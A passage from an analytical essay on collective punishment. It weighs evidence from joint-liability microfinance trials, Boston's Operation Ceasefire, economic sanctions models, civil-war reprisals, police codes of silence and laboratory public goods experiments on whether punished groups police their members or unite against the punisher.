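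Giné and Karlan tested joint liability with the Green Bank of Caraga, a for-profit rural bank in the Philippines that lent to women with small businesses. First loans were between 1,000 and 5,000 pesos (roughly $18 to $90), at 2.5 percent interest a month. The women formed groups of five within lending centres, which met weekly and usually started with 15 to 30 members. If a woman didn't pay, the other four in her group were liable first, and then the whole centre.

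In the first trial, the bank took all 169 of its centres on the island of Leyte and converted a random half to individual liability, so that each woman in those centres answered only for her own loan. The existing borrowers had all joined under joint liability without knowing that the rule would change, so both halves had gone through the same selection. Any difference in repayment between them had to come from the effects of joint liability after borrowers joined, which include policing.

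After three years, Giné and Karlan found no increase in default in the converted centres, but women there monitored each other's loans less. The study had direct evidence of policing, so it didn't have to be inferred from good behaviour. Joint liability made members watch one another more, as Levinson would expect, but with no detectable effect on repayment.

One possible reason is that the bank kept the weekly meetings in both kinds of centre, so a woman who fell behind still had to face her neighbours. Another is that she wanted larger loans in future, and the bank based those partly on whether she had repaid the last one. The bank's credit officers could also choose whether to enforce joint liability. If they often chose not to, the trial removed only a weak threat, and removing a strong one might have done more damage.

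One result suggests that joint liability mattered to some borrowers. Women with weaker social networks before the change were more likely to have trouble repaying under individual liability than similar women who stayed under joint liability. Well-connected women may repay under either contract to keep their neighbours' respect, while women with weaker networks need a formal obligation. But Giné and Karlan's main result implies that these women were too few, or the effect on them too small, to change the overall default rate.

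Joint liability also drove some clients away. Someone who always pays her own debts has good reason to avoid a contract that makes her pay other people's. The centres converted to individual liability grew larger, mostly because new clients were more likely to stay, although existing clients with larger loans were more likely to leave. J-PAL's *Group Versus Individual Liability in the Philippines*, a summary by the research network that promotes such trials, reports that individual liability made existing centres 13.7 percentage points less likely to close.

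In the second trial, the bank expanded into new areas and randomly offered each community joint liability, individual liability, or joint liability that changed to individual liability after the first loan. People knew the terms before they joined, so each type of loan could have attracted different borrowers. There was again no statistically significant difference in repayment. However, the bank's credit officers were less likely to succeed in setting up a centre under individual liability, reportedly because they did not want to lend in some communities without guarantors.

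That reluctance may explain why published descriptions of this trial differ on its size. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Group versus Individual Liability for Microfinance Borrowers in the Philippines* gives 124 communities, while J-PAL gives 68. J-PAL's total for both trials is 237 lending centres, which is 68 more than the 169 on Leyte, so the smaller number may count only the communities where a centre opened. If so, the comparison of repayment leaves out the places where officers expected the most trouble, and individual liability may look safer than it would have been if centres had opened in every community.

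A trial in rural Mongolia also found no difference in repayment between joint-liability and individual loans (Attanasio, Augsburg, De Haas and colleagues, 2015, *The Impacts of Microfinance*). Researchers randomly assigned 40 villages to receive joint-liability loans for women, individual loans, or neither. Women who could get joint-liability loans were more likely to run businesses, and their households ate better. Individual loans had no significant effect on either.

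The paper suggests that joint liability may have discouraged women from spending the money on things other than their businesses. It infers this policing from differences in how much borrowers gave to relatives and friends. But a woman might also have been more careful without any pressure from her group, because she didn't want to let it down. Or joint liability may have attracted women who were already keener to start a business.

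Policing should be easier among borrowers than among punished villagers, because borrowers chose the arrangement, knew its terms, and could leave if they disliked it. But defaults often result from illness or a bad season, which peer pressure can't prevent. That could be one reason more monitoring in the Philippines didn't bring in more money.

### Gangs that answer for each other's shootings

Focused deterrence applies a group penalty to people who have committed serious crimes. Police and prosecutors identify the gangs behind a city's shootings, meet some of their members, and warn that they will all focus their enforcement on the next gang whose member kills someone. The best-known example is Operation Ceasefire in Boston, which began giving this warning in 1996.

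The officials could not convict a whole gang of a murder, so they pursued its members individually for other offences. After a shooting, police might break up the gang's drug trade, serve old arrest warrants and stop members drinking in public. Probation officers checked curfews more strictly, and federal prosecutors took cases that would bring long sentences. Meanwhile, social workers and clergy offered help to anyone who wanted to leave gang life. The programme's designers hoped that members would restrain each other, because a personal quarrel could now ruin business for everyone.

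Braga, Kennedy, Waring and colleagues (2001) evaluated the programme in *Problem-Oriented Policing, Deterrence, and Youth Violence*. Average monthly homicide victims aged 24 and under fell from 3.5 before the programme to 1.3 afterwards, a drop of 63 percent. Emergency calls about shots fired fell by 32 percent and gun assaults by 25 percent. Several of the evaluators had helped to design the programme. They also had no control group of Boston gangs, so they compared the city with others.

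Youth homicide was falling across the United States at the time. In *Did Ceasefire, Compstat, and Exile Reduce Homicide?*, Rosenfeld, Fornango and Baumer (2005) compared Boston with other large American cities, controlling for conditions known to affect violent crime. They too found a larger fall in youth gun homicides in Boston, but judged the number of deaths too small to support a strong conclusion about the programme.

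*Deterring Gang-Involved Gun Violence* (Braga, Hureau and Papachristos, 2014) evaluated a later revival of Ceasefire by matching Boston gangs that had received the warning with similar gangs that had not. Shootings involving the warned gangs fell by 31 percent relative to the others, which makes a national trend an unlikely explanation. However, the police did not assign the warnings at random, and may have chosen gangs at the height of a feud that was about to die down.

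Evaluations from other cities mostly point the same way. Braga, Weisburd and Turchan (2018), in *Focused Deterrence Strategies and Crime Control*, reviewed 24 of them, half of which concerned gangs or similar groups. On average, crime fell by a moderate amount, about 0.38 standard deviations, and the gang programmes had the largest effects. But none of the evaluations was a randomised trial, and those with better comparison groups reported smaller effects.

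Focused deterrence probably does reduce shootings, but it is much less certain that it does so by making gang members restrain each other. The Boston evaluations counted deaths, calls and assaults, which don't show whether one member talked another out of a shooting or took his gun away, so policing within gangs is only an inference. Some members might have stayed at home because they feared prison themselves, and others may have taken the jobs and counselling on offer. Police may also have arrested the most likely shooters in the crackdowns. Any of these would reduce shootings even if gang members didn't restrain each other.

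The crackdowns also partly resembled selective punishment. A gang member attracted attention because of somebody else's shooting, but he went to prison for his own drug dealing or broken probation. That may have made the penalty seem fairer to him, and he could protect himself by obeying the law even if his friends did not. Templer had no comparable individual offenses to use against most of the people of Tanjong Malim.

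## The case for solidarity: why punished groups unite

Boston's officials hoped that gang members would restrain anyone who was about to bring a crackdown on them all. Britain had a similar hope for the white minority in Rhodesia, whose government under Ian Smith declared independence in November 1965 to avoid Black majority rule. Britain imposed economic sanctions and expected white voters to tire of the hardship and abandon Smith, but they stood by him.

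In *On the Effects of International Economic Sanctions* (1967), the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung rejected what he called the naive theory, in which economic hardship leads to political collapse. He argued that hardship can unite a society, at least at first. He expected this when people see the sanctions as an attack on all of them, feel no tie to the attacker, and see no better goal than the one they are suffering for.

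Baliga and Sjöström (2023), in *Optimal Compellence*, highlight another part of Galtung's account, the "conspicuous sacrifices" of Rhodesia's leaders. Smith cycled to work, which suggested to white citizens that he shared their hardship. Galtung summed up their attitude as "We would rather suffer at your hands than give in". Only a small part of the population united in this way, since the Black majority had little reason to defend a government that excluded them.

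Galtung's explanation relies on a feeling of solidarity. The economists Baliga and Sjöström show that citizens might also back their leader out of calculation, based on what they believe about the punisher.

### What the citizen doesn't know

The model has three players. A foreign power wants a smaller country to give something up, such as a weapons programme. The country's leader decides whether to comply. A citizen, who represents the whole population, can leave the decision to the leader or attempt an uprising. If the uprising succeeds, the country complies.

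The foreign power is either a Dove or a Hawk. A Dove will leave the country in peace once it complies, while a Hawk will take advantage of its weakness, and neither can make a binding promise beforehand. The leader knows from his spies and diplomats which kind he faces. The citizen knows only that the power is a Hawk with probability h, and he doesn't know how much the leader personally gains by refusing, perhaps in prestige or in control over a restless population. So when the leader refuses, the citizen can't tell whether he is doing it to protect the country or for his own gain.

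The power can impose a targeted penalty t on the leader and a comprehensive penalty c on the citizen, and both end if the country complies. The leader's private gain from refusing is θ. The citizen gains λ from peace and loses Ω if a Hawk exploits the country.

| What the country does | Leader gets | Citizen gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | θ − t | −c |
| Complies with a Dove | 0 | λ |
| Complies with a Hawk | a loss greater than t | −Ω |

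A leader who faces a Hawk always refuses, because complying would cost him more than the sanctions do. A leader who faces a Dove complies only if t is greater than θ. Call the probability of that F(t). A successful uprising is then worth

(1 − h)λ − hΩ

to the citizen, while leaving the decision to the leader is worth

−c + (1 − h)F(t)(λ + c).

He rebels if the first amount is at least as large as the second. The uprising's chance of success doesn't affect his choice, because in this model he loses nothing if it fails.

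Comprehensive sanctions make citizens suffer more for staying loyal and so encourage an uprising, while targeted sanctions discourage one. If sanctions hurt the leader badly enough, citizens can expect him to settle with a Dove, and can take a refusal as a sign that the danger is real. On this reading, Smith's bicycle mattered because a leader who suffers with everyone else has less reason to prolong a quarrel for his own benefit.

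A Hawk gains nothing from targeted sanctions, since the leader will never comply with him, so he would like to use comprehensive ones to provoke an uprising. But if comprehensive sanctions revealed that he was a Hawk, the citizen would see the leader as the country's defender and support the leader. A Hawk therefore chooses the same sanctions as a Dove would, and in the basic version of the model the citizen learns nothing from the choice.

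### A numerical case

Suppose that Ω is 10, λ is 4, and the leader's private gain is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. With a targeted cost of 2, he would settle with a Dove 20 percent of the time, and with a targeted cost of 8, he would do so 80 percent of the time. The comprehensive cost to the citizen is 4 in both cases.

| Chance of a Hawk (h) | Targeted cost (t) | Value of a successful uprising | Value of leaving it to the leader | Citizen's choice |
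|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | −1.6 | −3.04 | rebel |
| 0.4 | 8 | −1.6 | −0.16 | stay loyal |
| 0.6 | 2 | −4.4 | −3.36 | stay loyal |

In the second case, the citizen suffers as much from the sanctions as in the first, but he trusts his leader to settle if settling is safe. In the third, he is more suspicious of the foreign power and would stay loyal even if his leader suffered nothing.

Suppose h is 0.4 and the power can impose a punishment of at most 8 on the leader and 4 on the citizen. If it imposes 8 on the leader and spares the citizen, a Dove gets what it wants 80 percent of the time. It could instead try to provoke an uprising by imposing 4 on the citizen, but it could then impose no more than 5 on the leader. Under this second plan, a Dove gets what it wants 65 percent of the time if uprisings succeed 30 percent of the time, and 85 percent if they succeed 70 percent of the time.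 Targeted measures therefore do better against a government that citizens can't easily remove. Imposing the maximum on both would be pointless, because the citizen would suffer without rebelling.

The citizen can learn more if the power knows how much the leader gains by refusing. A Dove would then use targeted measures against every leader who would yield to them, and comprehensive measures only against the rest. A citizen who saw only comprehensive measures would raise his estimate of the probability that he faces a Hawk from 0.4 to about 0.77. With no pressure on the leader, it would then take a comprehensive cost of about 6.8 to make the citizen rebel, compared with 1.6 in the basic version.

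People who are punished as a group may reason in a similar way. If the punisher could have punished only the culprits but chose to hurt everyone, his choice suggests that he is hostile to the group. Templer had no list of culprits at Tanjong Malim, so the villagers could infer less about his intentions from the curfew.

Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the model with historical examples but don't test it. The model also represents the population as a single citizen, which is a strong simplification because real people have to organise an uprising and may disagree about whether to have one.

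### When staying out isn't safe

A villager in a civil war may join the rebels more for his own safety than for his country's future. If soldiers choose their victims by village, age or sex, he gains no safety by staying out. He may gain some by joining, because rebels have warnings of raids, safe houses and escape routes that other villagers lack. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007) make this argument in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*. Many scholars have assumed instead that joining a rebellion is much more dangerous than staying at home, which makes it hard to explain why anyone joins.

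People who join the rebels after a reprisal don't have to like them and may simply be frightened. In *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas separates support as an attitude from support as behaviour and makes no assumption about what people privately prefer.

Kalyvas and Kocher cite interviews by the sociologist Jocelyn Viterna, who found that many women in El Salvador's civil war had joined the guerrillas mainly to survive the army's scorched-earth campaign. About 70 percent of El Mozote's inhabitants had left before the army's massacre there, and several dozen of those who left had joined the guerrillas or supported the government. The people the soldiers found and killed were the least politically committed.

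Innocent people can be in more danger than guilty ones even when the punisher tries to be selective. In Vietnam, the American Phoenix Program collected names of suspected Vietcong agents so that soldiers and police could capture or kill them. From 1971, its staff classed a suspect as confirmed if three independent sources, or one "irrefutable" source, had identified him.

| Fate of suspects, 1971–72 | Confirmed (8,079) | Unconfirmed (50,889) |
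|---|---|---|
| Killed | 4.5% | 20.3% |
| Captured | 1.4% | 32.2% |
| Defected | 0.2% | 15.3% |
| Still at large | 93.9% | 32.1% |

Kalyvas and Kocher think that most confirmed suspects were real agents who knew how to hide, while many of the others were innocent and had no help. They estimate that the programme killed or captured at least 38 innocent people for every agent. The estimate assumes that agents were equally hard to catch whether or not the staff had confirmed them. If minor agents were both harder to confirm and easier to catch, many more of the victims were Vietcong than they estimate. Suspects may also have had to survive for some time before the staff could confirm them. Kalyvas and Kocher find little support for either explanation in the records, but say they can't rule out the second.

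Their other figures come from the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the last year of German occupation. The Germans and their Greek allies killed about 2.35 percent of civilian men of military age there, and the rebels killed about 2.47 percent, for a total of about 4.8 percent. Fighting killed 20 of about 500 local rebels, or 4 percent, and 14 of about 300 militiamen on the German side. Kalyvas and Kocher conclude that combatants were clearly safer than civilians. But the rebels' death rate was not far below the civilians', and with so few rebel deaths the difference could easily be chance.

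The Argolid figures also complicate the argument about punishment. A civilian there was less likely to be killed by the Germans and their allies than a rebel was to die fighting. Staying out was about as dangerous as joining only because the rebels killed civilians too, and a man could probably reduce that danger by joining them. The safer conclusion is that joining added little to a man's risk, which is still a problem for a punisher who wants to deter recruits.

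Indiscriminate violence can even help rebels control their own supporters. The Vietcong punished people who didn't pay its taxes by making them stay in hamlets that the government was shelling. But rebels benefit only if they are strong enough to offer protection. Kalyvas and Kocher report that where rebels were too weak, civilians fled, as in Darfur, or went over to the government, as in Guatemala and Peru.

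### A threat to everyone

Someone who joins a group for safety may leave when he finds a safer place. An older argument, going back to the German sociologist Georg Simmel, is that a common enemy strengthens people's sense that they belong together. William Graham Sumner, an American sociologist, wrote in 1906 that "the exigencies of war with outsiders are what make peace inside". Murray (2017), in *The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, quotes this line and a condition that Lewis Coser added in 1956, that members must see the entire group as threatened.

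Collective punishment meets Coser's condition almost by definition. A curfew gives everyone in a neighbourhood the same grievance. If the police arrest one man instead, his neighbours can tell themselves that he brought it on himself and that they have nothing to fear.

But a common threat doesn't always unite a group. Stein's *Conflict and Cohesion* (1976) reviewed research from several disciplines and found that the hypothesis was "not uniformly true". A group needs some cohesion before the threat arrives, and its members must be able to meet the threat together. Neighbours who barely know one another may hide food from each other when rations fall. Even close friends may give up on a common defence if nothing they do together can help.

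Research on American presidents also suggests caution. Murray reports that the president's approval rating did not change, on average, across all major deployments of American forces short of combat between 1950 and 1984. Well-publicised deployments during a crisis raised it by only 2 or 3 percentage points. Full-scale wars and attacks like those of 11 September 2001 produced much larger increases. But most of these crises did not hurt ordinary Americans, so they are weak evidence about people who are themselves being punished.

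A punished group may look united partly because its dissenters have stopped talking. Similarly, when opposition politicians stop criticising the president in a crisis, the public hears only his side and his approval rises.

Members of a group can also keep peace with one another without affection. *War with Outsiders Makes Peace Inside* (Münster and Staal, 2011) models people who divide their resources between production, fighting other groups and fighting members of their own. Heavy fighting between groups goes with less fighting inside them, although nobody in the model feels any loyalty. This kind of peace can be unwelcome to a punisher who wants members to police each other, because policing requires them to confront one another.

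### Feuds in Corsica

Families should be the groups most likely to unite, and nineteenth-century Corsica was famous for family feuds. The sociologist Roger Gould used Corsican court records to study when relatives fought for one another. In *Collective Violence and Group Solidarity*, he criticised other sociologists for assuming that whatever makes two groups hostile also unites each of them. A man whose cousin has quarrelled with another family may hate that family and still prefer to let his brothers do the fighting. Gould argued that scholars who overlook this free-rider problem expect more group conflict than there is.

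In *Revenge as Sanction and Solidarity Display*, Gould argued that revenge could be a deliberate sanction against collective aggression rather than an automatic response to any injury. If he was right, a family might leave a man to settle a personal fight by himself but retaliate together when several members of another family attacked. Punishing the whole family for that man's conduct would then give his relatives a reason to join in.

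Reputation could also give groups a reason to unite. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Roger V. Gould*, a summary of his later research, Gould thought that groups claim rank by showing cohesion, and that collective violence occurs when others come to doubt their solidarity. A family that gave up one of its members under pressure might invite more pressure from its rivals, so even relatives who thought he was guilty would have a reason to refuse.

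*Blood Revenge in Civil War* describes another solution to the free-rider problem. Where custom demands revenge, a man who fails to avenge a relative suffers stigma, so he can't comfortably leave the job to others. If he can't reach the killer, he may target someone else from the killer's military, ethnic or religious group. The pressure relatives put on one another to keep up the fight resembles the norms of opposition in Heckathorn's models.

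### Groups that split

The most serious objection to this case is that people under pressure may blame whoever brought it on them. Some of the villagers at Tanjong Malim did give the government information. Baliga and Sjöström themselves cite research linking comprehensive sanctions to social unrest and changes of government, and they credit years of such sanctions with ending apartheid in South Africa. People who were indifferent to their government's policy may start to oppose it once they suffer for it.

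This refutes the claim that punished groups always unite, but a split doesn't necessarily help the punisher. In *Violence and the Social Construction of Ethnic Identity*, Fearon and Laitin reviewed a set of books on ethnic violence and found that they most often described elites provoking violence to gain or keep power. In several cases, the violence stemmed from rivalry between extremists and moderates within one ethnic group. Moderates find it harder to defend a deal with the other side once that side has attacked the whole group. Extremists may therefore want a reprisal, and Kalyvas and Kocher expect many rebel organisations to welcome or even provoke one.

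Members who do blame their leaders may also be unable to act. Baliga and Sjöström cite a study by Peksen and Drury, which found that authoritarian governments often respond to sanctions with more repression, and that repression increases more under comprehensive sanctions. This can make it harder for people to remove their government even when sanctions have made them angrier at it.

The London Blitz shows how a punisher can lose the advantage of a division within the group it punishes. German bombs at first fell heavily on the working-class East End, and Harold Nicolson, a member of Churchill's government, recorded much bitterness there and a rumour that a crowd had booed the King and Queen. He also noted a friend's opinion that there might have been a revolution if the Germans had spared the richer districts further west. The bombing then spread to those districts and Buckingham Palace,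 and the Queen said, "Now we can look the East End in the eye." A diary and a royal remark are weak evidence of what the East End thought, but spreading the bombing made it harder for poorer Londoners to believe that the rich were letting them suffer alone.

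## What decides between policing and solidarity

The bombed East Enders had no offender among them to restrain, but the neighbours of a village thief may stop him, shield him or look away. Their choice depends mainly on whether they know who he is, whether they can stop him without too much risk or trouble, whether stopping him will spare them the punishment, and whether they see the punisher as legitimate or as an enemy.

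These conditions matter because collective punishment has little advantage as a deterrent if members do nothing about one another. Miceli and Segerson (2004), in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, model a single offender hiding among innocent people who have no influence over him. Suppose the authority can either fine each of ten members 100 or draw one by lot and fine him 1,000. The offender expects to lose 100 either way, so both deter him equally. If the authority can improve its odds of identifying him by investigating, it does better to punish one suspect. *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* identifies an exception. Members may be too poor to pay the larger fine, so the authority has to spread the penalty to maintain deterrence.

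### Knowing the offender and being able to stop him

The legal scholar Richard Posner argued that collective liability suited early societies because people had little privacy. As *Of Sinners & Scapegoats* recounts, he described places without separate rooms or doors, where everybody knew everybody else's business. Relatives who would have to pay for a man's wrongs had good reason to inform on him and knew enough to do so. If a modern city fined a whole street, most of the people paying might never have met the offender.

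But members may know who the offender is and still do nothing. Police officers often know which colleagues are violent, and they can legally arrest them. Yet officers almost never report these colleagues, according to London Business School's *What 'the blue wall of silence' means for police reform*, which summarises a lecture by the economist Jean-Pierre Benoît. In 1994 a New York City commission found a "pervasive code of silence" that influenced honest officers as well as corrupt ones. Colleagues often ostracise officers who speak out, and some former officers say they were threatened after testifying.

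In Muehlheusser and Roider's model (*Black Sheep and Walls of Silence*, 2004), an honest team member may keep quiet about conduct he dislikes, even without being threatened, because team members benefit from cooperating with each other. For example, an officer has a reason not to report his partner if he may need the partner's help later.

### Assurance

Even members who can stop an offender need to believe that doing so will help them. The economist Thomas Schelling explains why in *The Art of Commitment*, part of his work on military threats. "One more step and I shoot" deters a man only if he believes he will be safe if he stops. When Schelling threatened one of his children with his anger, another would undermine the threat by saying "Daddy's mad already". An enemy who expects an attack whatever he does also has more reason to strike first.

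He also distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence, a threat meant to make somebody act. With deterrence, every day that the target stays back and nobody shoots is more evidence that staying back works. With compellence, the target has to act before he finds out whether the punisher will stop. He also may not know how much to do, because "do something" is a vaguer instruction than "do nothing".

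A demand that a group control its members is often vague. Villagers told to restrain their young men can't be sure how many names or arrests will be enough. Frankpledge avoided this problem by requiring a tithing to produce one particular man. Schelling describes another solution, which the British used when they bombed Arab villages whose men had carried out raids. They warned the inhabitants to leave before the bombing, and demanded a fine and hostages as well as an end to the raids. A tribe could hand over money and people at once, but it could show that it had stopped raiding only by not raiding for a long time. Holding hostages apparently also let the British enforce the terms later without more bombing.

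Making a threat more frightening can weaken the accompanying assurance that people who comply will be spared. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* calls this the assurance dilemma. A government strong enough to starve a village can also keep starving it after it complies. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that whether people believe an assurance depends on the coercer's power and reputation for restraint. Templer's decision to lift the curfew at Tanjong Malim after 13 days may therefore have made his assurances more believable to the next village he threatened.

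### A numerical illustration

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone in a group will commit an offence unless another member stops him. An offence brings punishment with probability 0.8, and each member then loses 100. A member who tries to restrain the offender loses 20 and succeeds half the time. A member who joins him loses 15 but cuts his own expected loss from punishment by 30 percent, perhaps because the offender's friends have hiding places.

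A member who does nothing expects to lose 80. If he restrains the offender, his expected loss depends on q, the probability that punishment comes even without an offence.

| | q = 0.1 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss if he does nothing | 80 | 80 |
| Expected loss if he restrains the offender, including the cost | 65 | 90 |
| Expected loss if he joins the offender, including the cost | 71 | 71 |
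| Net gain from restraint | 15 | −10 |
| Net gain from joining | 9 | 9 |

When q is 0.1, restraint gives him an even chance of an expected loss of 80 or 10. The average is 45, and the effort of restraint raises the total to 65. When q is 0.6, preventing the offence only reduces his expected loss from 80 to 60, which isn't worth the effort. Joining is then his best choice, although only the assurance has changed.

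Restraint stops being the best choice well before assurance collapses. Its net gain is 20 − 50q, so joining becomes the better choice once q exceeds 0.22, and above 0.4 even doing nothing is better than restraining others. Similarly, in research on criminal courts reviewed in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, Polinsky and Shavell concluded that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence.

A severe penalty encourages policing only if members trust the assurance. If the penalty triples to 300 when q is 0.1, restraint gains a member 85 and joining gains him 57. If q is 0.6, restraint gains him only 10, while joining still gains him 57. With these numbers, once q reaches 0.32, no penalty is heavy enough to make restraint better than joining.

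q can be high even if the punisher never punishes without an offence. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that somebody whom this member can't reach will commit an offence, and the group faces the same 0.8 risk of punishment whether there is one offence or several. Then q is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6. To the member, this looks much the same as being under an arbitrary punisher.

A member's gain from restraint also depends on whether he knows who the offender is and on the cost of restraining him. In the earlier case, q is 0.1 and restraint gains a member 15. If he must guess which of two men is the offender, restraint prevents the offence only a quarter of the time, and he loses 2.5 by trying. If he knows the man but risks a beating that raises the cost of restraint to 30, he gains 5, which is less than he would gain by joining.

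This calculation leaves out his neighbours. If one of them restrains the offender, he gains 35 at no cost, compared with a net gain of 15 if he does it himself. Once a neighbour has acted, a second, independent attempt would prevent only another quarter of the offences, which is worth 17.5 to him but costs 20. Everyone therefore hopes that somebody else will act first. Heckathorn's hypocritical compliance partly solves this problem.

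It also leaves out feelings. A man may refuse to hand over his brother whatever the punishment, or may count the shame of doing so as a further loss of 10, which is enough here to make joining the better choice. Anger at the punisher can make joining attractive to someone who gains no safety by it. Other feelings favour restraint. A villager disgusted by what the offender did may want to stop him even if no one threatens the village. And joining makes people safer only if the offender's side can protect them, which Kalyvas and Kocher's weaker rebels could not do.

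### How members see the punisher

Two villages under identical curfews may have quite different estimates of q. People who think the punisher wants to end the attacks will expect the curfew to end when the attacks do, while people who think he hates them will expect him to find another excuse to continue it. Members' view of the punisher therefore affects their choice partly through assurance, as it does for Baliga and Sjöström's citizen, who has to guess whether he faces a Dove or a Hawk.

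Whether people think an authority is legitimate can matter separately from whether they trust it to keep its word. A villager may be certain that a colonial government will keep its word but still think it has no right to be there, so he might refuse to inform even when informing would benefit him. Research on the police offers some support for this. In a book on the code of silence, Kutnjak Ivković, Maskàly and colleagues found that officers' views of whether discipline was fair seemed to affect whether they would report misconduct. However, the finding is based on what officers said they would do, and an officer who has already decided to protect a friend may call the discipline unfair to justify himself.

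Still, it suggests a difficulty peculiar to collective penalties. The punisher needs help from people who haven't offended, and he punishes them to get it. Some will accept that he had no other means, as The Spectator did on the villagers' behalf, but they are more likely to if he has visibly tried to find the culprit first.

### Concealment

Members can also avoid punishment by hiding the offence. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines this temptation in companies, which American law often holds liable for employees' crimes even when the employees disobeyed company policy. This liability gives a company good reason to make crimes harder to commit, for instance by locking warehouses and hiring carefully. But it may also discourage the company from monitoring its staff, investigating suspicions or reporting what it finds. These measures may deter employees,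 but they also expose the crimes that still happen, and the company pays for those.

Suppose a company's employees commit ten offences a year, the authorities discover 20 percent of them, and each discovery costs the company 100. The company expects to pay 200 a year. If it monitored its employees and reported the results, they would commit only seven offences, but the authorities would learn of 80 percent of them and the company would pay 560. Even if monitoring cost nothing, the company would pay less by ignoring the problem. It would also have almost three times as many offences on record with monitoring as without it, 5.6 a year instead of two, even though its employees committed fewer.

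Arlen and Kraakman recommend heavy penalties that the authorities reduce for companies that monitor and report. In the example, a reduced penalty of 25 per offence would bring the monitoring company's bill to 140, less than the 200 it would pay if it didn't monitor. They want some liability to remain even for companies that do everything required, so companies still gain from preventing offences. They also warn against paying companies for reports, because a company might encourage an offence, profit from it, and then collect the reward for reporting it.

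If the authorities fine a whole village for every theft they hear of, a villager who finds stolen goods in his cousin's barn may tell his cousin to stop stealing and also make sure nobody hears about the goods already taken. Members of a group can therefore police each other while hiding offences from the punisher, and a punisher who notices only that nobody reports thefts will miss the policing.

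Workplace safety schemes show how hard it is to establish that people are concealing something. Some employers reward workers for low rates of reported injuries, and a whole team may lose its reward if one member reports an injury. Experts told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that coworkers might then press an injured colleague to keep quiet, especially if the injury was minor or easy to hide and the reward was large, according to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Workers from Reporting Injuries?* (2012). But GAO found only two studies of how these schemes affect reporting, and neither found a relationship. The schemes do give workers a reason to hide injuries, but there are too few studies to tell how often they do so.

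Hiding offences can eventually hurt innocent members too. London Business School notes that investigators have come to expect officers to defend one another, and often disregard what they say in a colleague's favour. Honest witnesses can then do little to help an officer who has done nothing wrong. He is less sure that innocence will protect him, which gives him another reason to rely on the group.

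### Telling the responses apart

If recorded offences fall after a collective penalty, members may have policed one another. Would-be offenders may also have held back out of fear for themselves, moved their activity elsewhere, or hidden it better. Each of these explanations should have other observable effects.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Policing | Members warn, watch, expel or report one another more often, and offences fall most where members know each other well |
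| Fear | Offences fall just as much among people whom no fellow member could watch or influence |
| Displacement | Offences rise in neighbouring places, against other victims, or in forms that carry no group penalty |
| Concealment | Counts that don't depend on members' reports, such as hospital admissions or surprise inspections, don't fall, and minor offences fall more than serious ones |

Deaths are hard to hide, so concealment is unlikely to explain much of the fall in youth homicides in Boston. A punisher who finds evidence that members police each other also has to check that this reduces offences, since the extra monitoring in the Philippine loan trial did not improve repayment.

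A punisher who suspects that members are hiding offences could stop penalising the group for offences its members report, but continue penalising it for those his inspectors find. If reports then rise while surprise inspections find about as many offences as before, members had probably been hiding offences.

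## Laboratory experiments on punishing the whole group

In a laboratory, researchers can threaten some groups but not others with a collective penalty and record much of what the members do next. That should make it easier to tell policing from fear or concealment than it was in Boston or Tanjong Malim. But most experiments on collective penalties give members no way to restrain one another, so they mainly show whether people behave better when their own misconduct will get others punished.

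### A shared pot with a group fine

Several of these experiments use the public goods game, in which each player decides how much of his money to pay into a shared pot. Chapkovski ran it with 108 students at Columbia University, who played 15 rounds in groups of three. Each player received 20 tokens a round, worth a dollar. Every token in the pot paid half a token to each of the three players, whoever had contributed it. If all three paid in everything, each ended the round with 30 tokens. But if one kept his 20 while the other two paid in everything, he ended with 40 and they ended with 20 each, so a selfish player would pay in nothing.

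Chapkovski then added fines. In each round, a computer had a one-in-three chance of checking the group's contributions. Under individual sanctions, anyone who had contributed fewer than 11 tokens lost 7. Under collective sanctions, all three players lost 7 if any of them had contributed fewer than 11. In two of the four treatments, players could also punish each other by spending 1 token to take 2 from a particular group-mate. The groups stayed the same throughout, but players couldn't identify individual group-mates from one round to the next.

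| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Individual sanctions | Collective sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Players could not punish each other | 8.20 | 8.06 |
| Players could punish each other | 11.35 | 10.03 |

Chapkovski concluded that collective sanctions were ineffective, and that they reduced cooperation when players could punish each other. Every treatment included either a collective or an individual fine, so "ineffective" means no better than individual sanctions. The experiment can't show whether a collective fine is better than no fine.

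The finding that collective sanctions reduced cooperation is also less certain than it looks. The difference between 11.35 and 10.03 is statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the test appears to treat all 855 contributions as separate observations. They came from 57 people in 19 groups, and members of a group react to each other from round to round. Chapkovski's simplest regressions, which allow for repeated choices by the same person, show no significant effect of collective sanctions across the four treatments. The difference also came entirely from women, who contributed less under collective sanctions (8.1 tokens against 12.0), while men contributed more (14.7 against 10.0). He hadn't set out to study gender, and with so few people this pattern may be due to chance.

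He predicted that players would punish free riders more when the whole group faced a fine, which is the policing Levinson expected. The paper never compares how much players punished each other under the two kinds of sanction, so the prediction remains untested.

A collective fine could also add little to the players' incentives in this game. If one member raises his contribution from 0 to 11 tokens, each of the others gains 5.5, so they have good reason to punish a free rider even when he alone would pay the fine. Avoiding a group fine is worth at most another 2.3 tokens to each of them, a third of 7. Many villagers in Malaya lost nothing directly when guerrillas ambushed an official, so a collective penalty changed their incentives much more.

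The fine was also too small to make a selfish player obey. Paying in 11 tokens cost him 5.5 and saved him at most 2.3. Under collective sanctions it usually saved him less, because somebody else might trigger the fine anyway. When players could punish each other, 36 percent of contributions under collective sanctions fell short of 11 tokens. If each of a player's two group-mates complied 64 percent of the time, he would save only about 1 token on average by complying. Even so, 28 percent of all contributions were exactly 11 tokens. Many players may have followed the rule at a loss, but people in such games often contribute about half of their money anyway.

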